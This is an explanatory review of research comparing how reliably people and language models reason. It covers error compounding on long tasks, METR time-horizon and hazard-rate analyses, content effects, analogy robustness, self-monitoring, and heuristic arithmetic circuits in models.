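Training in reasoning removed the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped by making them work out each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation. Telling those models to check their answers helped less and did not fully solve the problem.

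Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, working without a reasoning chain, fell short of that threshold even with four words, while R1, which used a reasoning chain, could add up over 100. The table also shows the error rate that p^n implies for four reasoning models from 2025.

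| Model | Longest list (steps) | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in about 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in about 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in about 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in about 540 steps |

On a test of single steps, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would be less than 0.2 percentage points apart. Sinha and colleagues conclude from such figures that small gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible, whereas the computer scientist Yann LeCun had used the same formula for compounding errors in 2023 to argue that language models were "doomed".

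The results for long lists may overstate how well models handle long tasks. Numbers can be added in any order, so a model may be able to combine several at once, but many real tasks have steps that depend on the result of the previous one. Sinha and colleagues also say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real-world tasks, because real steps vary in difficulty and a task may have several workable plans. Their general claim that failures on long tasks reflect poor execution, not poor reasoning, fits failures on the Tower of Hanoi better than failures on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle.

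### Task length in human time

Real work rarely divides into equal steps. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR calculates it by running each model several times on a set of mostly software tasks and fitting a curve to its success rate.

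The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that these curves resembled radioactive decay. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an AI agent, a model that works on a task autonomously, has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is the p^n model with minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is

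S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and the 80% horizon is the length at which S(t) = 0.8:

t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h.

The 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues reported were shorter than a constant failure rate predicts, at a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons. The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon on METR's original tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

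The estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at 1 hour 49 minutes. But even with a 50% horizon that short, a constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. METR's 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show a similar gap. The model's 50% horizon is 12 hours and its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, whereas a constant rate would imply almost four hours.

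These models fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a model with a constant failure rate would. This could be because their failure rate drops as a task goes on, because the tasks differ in difficulty, or because the fitted curve exaggerates the difference.

### A failure rate that declines

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task. This is the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to study how machine parts wear out. It adds a shape parameter k to Ord's formula:

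S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant when k is 1, rises when k is above 1, and declines when k is below 1. If the rate declines, a solver who has got through the first part of a task is less likely to fail in the next.

Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones. For people attempting the same tasks, it was about 0.37. In a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that this evidence counted against his constant-rate model. The table shows what different values of k would mean for solvers with a 50% horizon of one hour.

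| Shape of the curve | Success on a 7.5-minute task | Success on a 1-hour task | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (k = 1) | 92% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Typical model (k = 0.6) | 82% | 50% | 9% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 73% | 50% | 22% |

If people and models had the same 50% horizon, people would thus do worse on short tasks and better on long ones. Hamilton suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, and that they may correct their errors better than models do. But the human curve combines results from different people. If one engineer gives up because they lack a skill the task needs, while another has it and finishes, the combined curve will flatten even if neither corrects errors especially well.

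A declining failure rate doesn't fully account for Claude Opus 4.5 either. With k = 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon is about 44 minutes, well above the measured 27 minutes. Ord had expected the model's k to be closer to the human value and was puzzled when Hamilton estimated that it was close to those of other models.

The uncertainty is greatest for users who need high reliability. METR's curve and Hamilton's Weibull curve fit the data about equally well, but they diverge for very short and very long tasks. According to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve gives, and the data aren't enough to tell which is right.

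### Easy tasks, hard tasks and the fitted curve

A curve like Hamilton's can arise even when the failure rate never changes within a task. Suppose that half of all tasks suit a model well and have a half-life of 16 hours, while the other half suit it badly and have a half-life of one hour. The model's overall 50% horizon is about three hours. Its 80% horizon is only about 40 minutes, because most failures on short tasks come from the badly suited half. A single constant rate with the same 50% horizon would give 58 minutes. Nearly all the long tasks the model completes are from the well-suited half, so its failure rate appears to decline.

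Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. Any success curve of the kind Hamilton fitted with k below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or even a rising one. Hamilton's results therefore can't show that models become more reliable as they work. The same objection applies to the human curve.

How long a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for models barely increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Claude Opus 4.5's 27-minute horizon falls within this range, so a small change in its success rate could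 move the estimate by many minutes.

METR's method may widen the gap further. METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off a single S-shaped curve, which assumes that success on very short tasks is almost certain. Models occasionally fail such tasks, and these failures flatten the fitted curve. In a March 2026 research note, METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had only improved, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.10 to at least 0.22, which closes more than half of the gap to 0.32. Part of the mismatch therefore seems to come from occasional failures that have little to do with length.

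Errors in the recorded human completion times also affect estimates of models' time horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this might raise 80% time horizons by around 20%, though METR considers anything from no change to a 50% increase possible.

The horizons apply only to the kind of work METR tested. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter.

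### Do models fail at random?

Running a model repeatedly on the same tasks can help separate random failures from tasks it can't do. If a model fails half of all tasks, it may have a 50% chance of solving each one, or it may always solve half and never solve the rest. Two runs on a randomly chosen task would both succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

METR's data are closer to the second case. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%. Many failures are therefore systematic, meaning that a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Shared conditions, such as a software fault on the day of testing, could also make results agree. Zhao found no clear sign of this, but the check could easily have missed a modest effect.

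Repeated runs also test whether the failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a two-hour task once, because both require two hours without a failure. This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks if the mixture is the same at every length. At a constant rate, requiring four successful runs in a row should therefore cut the 50% horizon by a factor of four. Zhao cites a 2026 analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found a cut of only 2.3 to 2.4 times.

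Zhao's own estimates support this. A typical strong model in METR's newer data was about as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a 1.4-hour task once. No model showed clear evidence of a declining failure rate. For the five strongest models in the older data, including o3 and GPT-5, the results were incompatible with a constant or declining rate under Zhao's assumptions. The newer data are less clear, because none of the ten strongest models gave that result when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

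A rising rate would fit the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, but the reasoning models they tested did not show it, and o3 and GPT-5 are reasoning models. The rate could equally rise because difficulty for a model grows faster than human working time, so that an eight-hour task is harder than eight one-hour tasks in a row. METR's data can't separate these explanations because no task appears at more than one length. Zhao proposes running models repeatedly on the same task cut off at several points, and inserting errors along the way to see whether the models recover.

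## Do people reason more robustly than models?

Human reasoning also depends on how a problem is presented, as psychologists documented long before language models existed. In the selection task, which Peter Wason made famous in the 1960s, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must choose the cards that could prove this rule false: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

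The right choice is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Many people choose A and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break it. They do much better with a familiar rule of the same form, such as "anyone drinking beer must be over 18". Given a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, they know to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that a problem's subject matter affects how well people reason about it, even when the logical form stays the same.

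Belief bias is a content effect in which people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All birds lay eggs, and ducks lay eggs, so ducks are birds" sounds acceptable. "All birds lay eggs, and crocodiles lay eggs, so crocodiles are birds" has the same form and an obviously false conclusion. Neither conclusion follows from its premises, but the error is harder to notice in the argument about ducks because its conclusion is true. A right answer can similarly hide an invalid step in a model's reasoning chain.

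People who know a rule don't always apply it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites an earlier study by Lupyan in which people who could correctly state how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for an odd number. Many of those who got it right still said it was "less even" than 400.

To describe such cases, psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Someone who mistakes 798 for an odd number has the competence to tell odd from even, but something, perhaps the two odd digits, interfered. It is easy to apply this distinction inconsistently, by attributing a person's mistake to a lapse but treating the same mistake by a model as proof that it can't reason. The distinction can also excuse any failure, so a claim of hidden competence needs evidence, such as errors that disappear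 when the supposed obstacle is removed.

### The dispute over analogies

In 2023, UCLA psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could reason by analogy without any training for the task. One of their tests used strings of letters. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter problem. It also beat people on digit matrices, which are grids of numbers that follow a pattern and have one entry missing.

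Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether this ability carries over to an unfamiliar alphabet. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or used a sequence of symbols instead, and gave the solver the new order with each problem. If e and m swap places, for example, the letter after d is m and the letter after l is e. Replacing the last letter with the next one in that alphabet then changes a b c d to a b c m, and i j k l to i j k e.

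They gave the problems to 263 online participants and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply in the altered ones, especially those made of symbols. Harder problems added differences between the example and the string to be changed, such as doubled letters, reversed order or numbers in place of letters. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all the alphabets.

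| Added differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

People could handle a new alphabet in an easy problem, but a single added difference cut their accuracy by more than half. With three added differences, neither people nor models did much worse in the altered alphabets, probably because their accuracy was already so low. GPT-3's score with one difference is slightly inflated because it excludes the symbol alphabets, which people found especially hard at that level.

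A model can be more accurate than people on a task on average and still be much less robust. On digit matrices with the missing entry in its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4 scored 81.0% and human participants scored 71.5%. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap elsewhere, GPT-4 fell to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%. GPT-4 could identify the gap's location in all nine positions on a simple grid, so it had not simply overlooked the gap. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or models.

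GPT-4 also seemed to be sensitive to the order of the options. In the original 2023 data, it had to pick which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. It chose correctly on 16 of 18 problems when the right story came first and on 11 when that story came second. Eighteen problems are too few to measure the size of such an effect, but in a new experiment with 245 people, Lewis and Mitchell also found a strong order effect in GPT-4 and none in people.

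Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the altered alphabets tested counting as well as analogy. A solver has to find each letter's position in a scrambled list, and language models were known to be bad at counting the items in a list. Webb and colleagues therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up positions without being told to, and was about as accurate as 196 new online participants. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than people. Of the errors made by the version with code, 46% followed a simpler but valid rule, compared with 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

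This is the right kind of evidence for a hidden competence, because removing the obstacle closed the gap. But the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to run code. The prompt told the version without code to give only an answer, while the version with code typically wrote a long reasoning chain first. That reasoning may have helped as much as the code did. Testing a version that reasoned without running code would have separated the two effects.

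The counting explanation has two other weaknesses. Lewis and Mitchell checked whether their models could name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, and they usually could. The models therefore had a sound basic grasp of the new order, though using it within a larger problem may be harder. Counting letters also has nothing to do with the gap in a digit matrix, where GPT-4 lost 33 percentage points. Webb and colleagues do have a good argument against the idea that GPT-3 had just memorised its answers, because they invented the digit matrices themselves and nothing like them was likely to be on the internet.

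The dispute concerns models that predate the first reasoning models. Lewis and Mitchell left out reasoning models and prompts that ask for a chain of thought because they were testing claims about immediate answers. Their results are good evidence that people were more robust than the models they tested on simple analogies, but little evidence about models that work through the new alphabet before answering.

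### Everyday cause and effect

Letter-string analogies are an unusual task for anyone. Studdiford and Lupyan instead used everyday situations, in 433 short problems about a person called Ali. In one, a glass is on a table, Ali bumps something and the glass breaks. The solver must decide whether Ali bumped the glass or a lamp. In January 2025, 142 online participants each answered 55 of the problems. The researchers also tested 46 models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.2.

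People answered correctly 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, while the open-weight Gemma-4-31B scored about the same as people. Human accuracy also varied widely between types of problem that should require similar knowledge.

| Kind of problem | Example | Human accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object | Ali pours water into an empty cup. Is the cup wet or dry? | 92 |
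| An action leaves an object unchanged | An empty glass is on the table, and Ali fills the sink. Is the glass wet or dry? | 79 |
| Compass directions to a distant place | Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around. Is it now north or south of Ali? | 64 |
| Compass directions to a nearby object | A painting is north of Ali, who turns around. Is it now north or south of Ali? | 58 |

Turning around doesn't change what is north of a person, so the last two rows should be equally easy. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a city brings to mind a map, with its fixed compass points, while a painting brings to mind a room.

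Another set of problems varied only the object. In each, an item is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. When the item was coffee, 79% of people gave the official answer, that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said this about stew.

Flaws in the problems may have lowered the human scores. A stew straight from the fridge would get warmer on a table, so whether the official answer is right depends on how warm the solver assumes the stew was. In one of the paper's sample problems, Milwaukee is south of Mark, who then goes west. This puts him north-west of the city, but the only options are north-east and south-east. Another sample problem lists the wrong answer first, where the correct one should be. If the test contained many such problems, people reasoned better than their 71% score suggests. But a faulty answer key can't explain why people gave such different answers about coffee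 and stew, so the content effect holds whichever answer is correct.

Models tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem as people did. Gemma-4-12B, which scored only 61%, had the results most like people's. Across 22 groups of problems, the correlation between its results and human accuracy was 0.89. Within 15 of the groups, its answers matched individual people's answers as closely as people's matched each other's. The strongest models were less like people because they avoided mistakes that people often made. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning chains on the problems that people got wrong more often.

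Earlier studies found similar overlaps in formal logic. In work from 2024, Lampinen and colleagues compared people and models on tasks that included syllogisms (short arguments like the one about ducks). Studdiford and Lupyan cite this work as evidence that content affects how both people and models reason.

The human mistakes don't seem to be random slips. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of people (70 according to their results, 49 according to their methods section) and later repeated questions that these people had got wrong. Participants' scores on the first and second presentations correlated at 0.60, and some people wrote justifications for their wrong answers. They also report that people were 3.84 times as likely to get a question wrong the second time if they had got it wrong the first time. This figure is hard to interpret because the comparison requires repeating questions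 that people got right too, and the described procedure repeats only the wrong ones. The correlation and the written justifications are still good reasons to think that inattention doesn't explain all the mistakes.

### Looking inside the models

Similar errors could have different causes, so Studdiford and Lupyan also looked at the models' internal calculations. They studied attention heads, the many small units that set a model's attention to earlier tokens. Their method, with the painting problem as an example, works as follows:

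1. Run the model on the original problem and record its preference for the right answer, which is its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one.
2. Run it on a version with a different relation ("south" instead of "north"), which changes the right answer, and on a version with a different object (a mountain instead of a painting), which doesn't.
3. Copy the activity of one head from an altered version into the run on the original problem, and measure how far the preference moves.
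4. Call the head abstraction-sensitive if changing the relation matters more, and content-sensitive if changing the object matters more.

Models had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads. In Gemma-4-12B, the activity of the content-sensitive heads better predicted which problems people would get wrong. When the researchers switched those heads off, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The combined results for 15 models showed the same pattern.

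Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models give human-like answers because they match patterns of content, and that people probably reason about everyday events in much the same way. The evidence about the models is fairly direct, but switching off the content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more than switching off random heads did. The content-sensitive heads tend to come early in the calculation, so removing them may disrupt everything that follows, and a badly damaged model would resemble people less whatever the removed heads had been doing. Choosing the random heads from the same early stages would have been a stricter control.

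The conclusion about people is based only on the resemblance between their answers and the models' answers. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they could reproduce the pattern of human answers through a different process. Studdiford and Lupyan also stress that people can represent abstract relations. Someone who says that the painting is now to the south can stop, think again and see the mistake.

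### Noticing that reasoning has gone wrong

Stepping back in this way is part of self-monitoring, which means keeping track of whether one's reasoning is going well and changing course when it isn't. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared self-monitoring in people and models. They listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science research, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a step and judging one's own ability. They then used GPT-4.1 to look for these elements in about 192,000 reasoning chains from 18 models and in 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud.

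The direct comparison between people and models is much smaller than these totals suggest. People solved 30 problems while thinking aloud, and 15 open-weight models, most released in 2025, produced 450 reasoning chains. Ten of the problems were story problems with a definite answer, ten required a diagnosis and a remedy (for example, when a close friend takes days to answer texts), and ten were case analyses with no single right answer.

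GPT-4.1 scored each element from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), and Li and colleagues adjusted the scores for length. For people, logical coherence averaged 1.81 in successful attempts and 1.02 in failed ones. Models' failed chains were almost as coherent as their successful ones, with a gap of only 0.18. People also spent 25% of their reasoning on monitoring and control when they failed, compared with 17% when they succeeded, including remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems". A listener could therefore often tell that a person was in trouble, while a reader of a model's chain had fewer signs of failure to look for. The olympiad graders similarly observed that human contestants usually know when they have failed.

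However, the models' failed chains contained much less checking of steps than their successful ones, with average scores of 0.21 and 0.79. The human scores were 0.32 for failed chains and 0.55 for successful ones. Looking for missing checks may therefore be a better way to spot a model's failed chain than looking for contradictions.

As problems became less well defined, people kept checking about as much and paid slightly more attention to their goals and their own limits. Models did less of all of these. Their score for managing goals fell by 0.39 from the story problems to the case analyses, while the human score rose by 0.09. Li and colleagues suggest that models monitor themselves mainly where they can recalculate an answer.

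These results don't show that people solved the problems better. The average scores imply that the judge marked about 38% of the human attempts as correct, compared with about 80% of the models'. The judge was again GPT-4.1. For questions without a checkable answer, it compared each response with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it could have marked down a sensible human answer written in a very different style.

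Failed attempts may also have been less coherent than successful ones simply because some participants weren't trying. A participant who wasn't trying would probably ramble and also get the answer wrong. Speech is naturally less orderly than text, and people often leave practised steps unsaid, but this alone wouldn't explain the gap, since both failed and successful attempts were spoken. Recordings of well-motivated people who failed would show how much of the gap was due to effort.

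### Telling models how to organise their reasoning

Li and colleagues next asked whether models would reason better if told how to approach a problem. Models most often started building a solution immediately, while successful attempts at less structured problems, by both people and models, tended to begin by identifying the relevant features. The researchers worked out which order of reasoning elements was associated with success on each type of problem, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned that order into written instructions. For a dilemma, the instructions were to identify the competing positions, list possible resolutions, and then work out the consequences of each.

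They tested 15 open-weight models on 50 problems of each of 11 types, with and without the instructions. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five models at each level of ability.

| Models | All problems | Well-defined problems | Ill-defined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five strongest | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Five weakest | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |

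The strongest models gained most on dilemmas, at 18.8 points. The weakest often lost accuracy, perhaps because they could not follow a plan and solve a problem at the same time. DeepScaleR, which has 1.5 billion parameters, fell by 13.1 points overall.

Li and colleagues conclude that capable models have abilities that they don't use unless told to, another example of the distinction between competence and performance. The gain on dilemmas is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers for questions without a checkable solution. The instructions may therefore have made the models' responses more like Claude's without improving their reasoning. The smaller gains on well-defined problems are less open to this objection. The comparison was with no instructions, so it also doesn't show that this particular order of steps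 helped. Equally detailed general advice might have helped as much.

### Choosing between right answers

Accuracy can't separate people from models on problems that both usually solve. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) instead examined which answer each solver chose on puzzles with three to eight correct answers. In one type of puzzle, the solver has to make 24 from four given numbers, and in another, the solver has to find a shortest path through a maze. The study compared 521 people with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and is one of the few comparisons to use models from 2026. People solved over 90% of the puzzles, and at least 98% of the models' answers were valid.

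To measure variety, Wang and colleagues used normalised entropy. If a puzzle has k correct answers and a share p of the responses picks each one, then

normalised entropy = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ k.

This score is 0 if every response is the same and 1 if the responses are spread evenly over all the correct answers. For a puzzle with four solutions, responses divided equally between two of them give 1/2. People averaged 0.82, compared with 0.48 for Claude, 0.45 for Gemini and 0.29 for GPT. On Sudoku, GPT's score was 0.02, so it nearly always made the same choice.

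Part of this gap arises because the human figure combines the choices of about a hundred people, while each model's figure comes from asking the same model a hundred times. One person who solved the same Sudoku repeatedly might be as predictable as GPT. But the three models resembled one another more than they resembled people, so using several models would not reproduce the full variety of human answers.

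Wang and colleagues also changed how the puzzles looked without changing their solutions. Outlining some cells or mirroring the board altered the models' choices more than people's. People were more influenced than models by the puzzle they had just solved, and tended to repeat the corresponding answer when the next puzzle had a related structure. Presenting numbers in a different order had little effect on either group. The study analysed only correct answers, so these shifts are not mistakes. They show that even recent models respond to features of a problem that don't affect its solution, and that people do too, though mostly to different features.

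People and models also differed in which types of puzzle were hard for them. Arithmetic was hardest for people, judging by the time they took, but models used the fewest tokens on it. Models used the most tokens on mazes, which took people less time than average. Within one type of puzzle, mostly the same examples were harder for both.

### Were the comparisons fair?

Most of the human participants in these studies were paid volunteers recruited online, and their working conditions differed from the models' in several ways.

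| Study | Conditions for people | Conditions for models |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Mitchell | 14 letter problems for 7 dollars, expected to take 20 to 30 minutes | Immediate answer |
| Webb and colleagues | 6 problems for 3 dollars, in at most 10 minutes | Answer only, or free to reason and run code |
| Studdiford and Lupyan | 55 problems with two options each | Asked for the answer only |
| Li and colleagues | Thinking aloud while solving | Long reasoning chain |
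| Wang and colleagues | 2 minutes and up to four tries per puzzle, with a bonus for each correct answer | One try, no tools |

The differences don't all favour the same side. In the perturbed puzzles of Wang and colleagues, between 11% and 24% of the human answers came after at least one rejected attempt, while the models got no second chance. The models in the early analogy tests had to answer without any working. Familiarity is also hard to equalise. Everyone who took the alphabet tests had known the ordinary alphabet since childhood, so people as well as models had to overcome strong habits to use the new order.

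None of these studies tested experts at the task. The near-expert human solvers of *GSM-Plus* lost no accuracy when the arithmetic problems changed, which suggests that training makes people more robust at what they are trained in. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that people manage formal problems partly by learning set procedures and using diagrams or pen and paper. Averages from online volunteers therefore show how people reason casually. They don't show how reliably an accountant or a mathematician works, which is the standard a model would need to meet to replace one.

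### Human advantages that survive

People do better on some problems than on others with the same structure, such as when one is about a painting and the other a city, or one is about a vowel and the other a glass of beer. This contradicts the claim that people reason from abstract structure while models only match patterns. People also aren't always more accurate on average, since DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 beat online volunteers by 16 points or more on everyday problems.

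People's best-supported advantage is that they stay accurate on simple problems presented in unfamiliar ways, such as with new alphabets or with the gap in a digit matrix moved. This advantage is well established against GPT-3 and GPT-4, and volunteers also did better than newer models on altered riddles when those models had extended reasoning switched off. It is uncertain whether the advantage holds against models that reason at length, because GPT-4 caught up on the alphabet problems once it could work them out. The newest models' sensitivity to outlined cells and mirror images suggests that some of the difference may remain.

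People's failures also seem easier for themselves and others to notice, although the think-aloud evidence comes from only 30 problems and from open-weight models. Therefore, someone who is right less often but shows clear signs of trouble may be safer to rely on for a particular answer than a model that is right more often but sounds the same when it is wrong. This advantage has limits, since the people who justified their wrong answers about Ali hadn't noticed anything wrong.

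## Why might a learned procedure be less reliable than a human one?

People coped better than GPT-4 with scrambled alphabets, perhaps because they learn procedures differently. A teacher tells a child the rule for adding numbers in columns, and the child practises it on a few hundred sums. A language model gets most of its procedures by learning to predict text, which doesn't require it to learn rules that work in every case. Researchers have proposed several ways this could make models unreliable, and have tested these ideas mostly on tasks that have a rule that always works, such as adding and decoding.

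### Common answers and common tasks

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system's weaknesses depend on the problem that shaped it. Language models learned to predict internet text, so they should do better when a task is common in that text and when the right answer is likely text. The researchers expected this to hold even where probability should not matter, and they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

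One task was to decode shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, so it appears online about 60 times as often as a shift of two, though it is no simpler. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

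Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, on four of the comparisons.

| Task | More common case | Less common case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Answer is a likely sentence: 51 | Answer is an unlikely string of words: 13 |
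| Reverse a list of words | Answer is a likely sentence: 97 | Answer is an unlikely string of words: 53 |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Usual version of the game: 42 | Rare version: 23 |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Input is a likely sentence: 21 | Input is an unlikely string of words: 11 |

A coded message has only one right decoding, so it shouldn't matter how common the decoded sentence is. McCoy and colleagues explain why it does matter with Bayes' rule:

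P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output).

The probability a model gives a candidate answer depends on how well the answer fits the coded message and how common it is in text generally. If the model could judge the fit perfectly, only one candidate would fit, and how common it is would not matter. Because the model's estimates are imperfect, it gives several candidates some chance, and the more common ones have an advantage.

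In one example, GPT-4 decoded the unusual name Annathon as Annabeth. If the coded letters fit Annathon nine times as well, but Annabeth is 20 times as common, the odds for the right name are 9 to 20, a probability of about 31%. If the letters fit Annathon 999 times as well, the probability rises to 98%. Better decoding therefore reduces the bias toward common answers, but only perfect decoding removes it. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave as if they multiplied these two factors, not that they actually do. The same bias could explain why several models gave the familiar answer of 3/4 for three ants that all walk clockwise.

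Both models could spell at least 99.8% of 1,000 test words, so an inability to see individual letters doesn't explain the errors. A better objection is that the models had to answer without special prompting, and working step by step can raise accuracy a great deal. McCoy and colleagues accept this. They claim that rare tasks and unlikely answers are harder for models, not impossible.

They also contrast the models with a person who has decoded one message and could presumably decode any other, whatever the shift. This may overestimate people, since someone decoding by hand would probably guess some words from context and could easily write Annabeth too.

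In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tasks to the preview version of OpenAI's o1 to test whether training in reasoning removes the effect. The model was still more accurate when the answer was more common. On the shift cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

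In the preview version of o1, the gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it came back when the tasks got harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When decoding shift ciphers, it did worse with a shift of 12 than with a shift of 13 unless the decoded sentence was a likely one. On acronyms, it scored 100% with the first letters of words and 99.9% with the second letters, though it used far more tokens for the second letters. Extra tokens alone don't make a procedure unreliable, since people also take longer over unfamiliar tasks. This version of o1 is now two years old, and the effect could be much smaller in current models.

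### Partial rules instead of one method

Other researchers have looked at models' internal calculations, because test scores can't show what procedure a model uses. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open-weight models, including Llama 3 8B, complete short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing steps. As in Studdiford and Lupyan's tests of attention heads, they copied in activity from a different problem, such as 21 + 17, to find which parts of a model matter for the answer.

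About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in a layer, were enough to get the sums right. A neuron here is a unit that produces a single number, and the layers are the successive rounds of calculation for each token. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons in Llama 3 8B to at least one simple rule. One neuron, for example, became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the probability of every number in that range.

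The model combines several rules to reach an answer. A rule for results between 150 and 180 and a rule for results ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and other overlapping rules would be needed to single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other sums. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same sum lowered accuracy far more than switching off neurons from rules that didn't apply.

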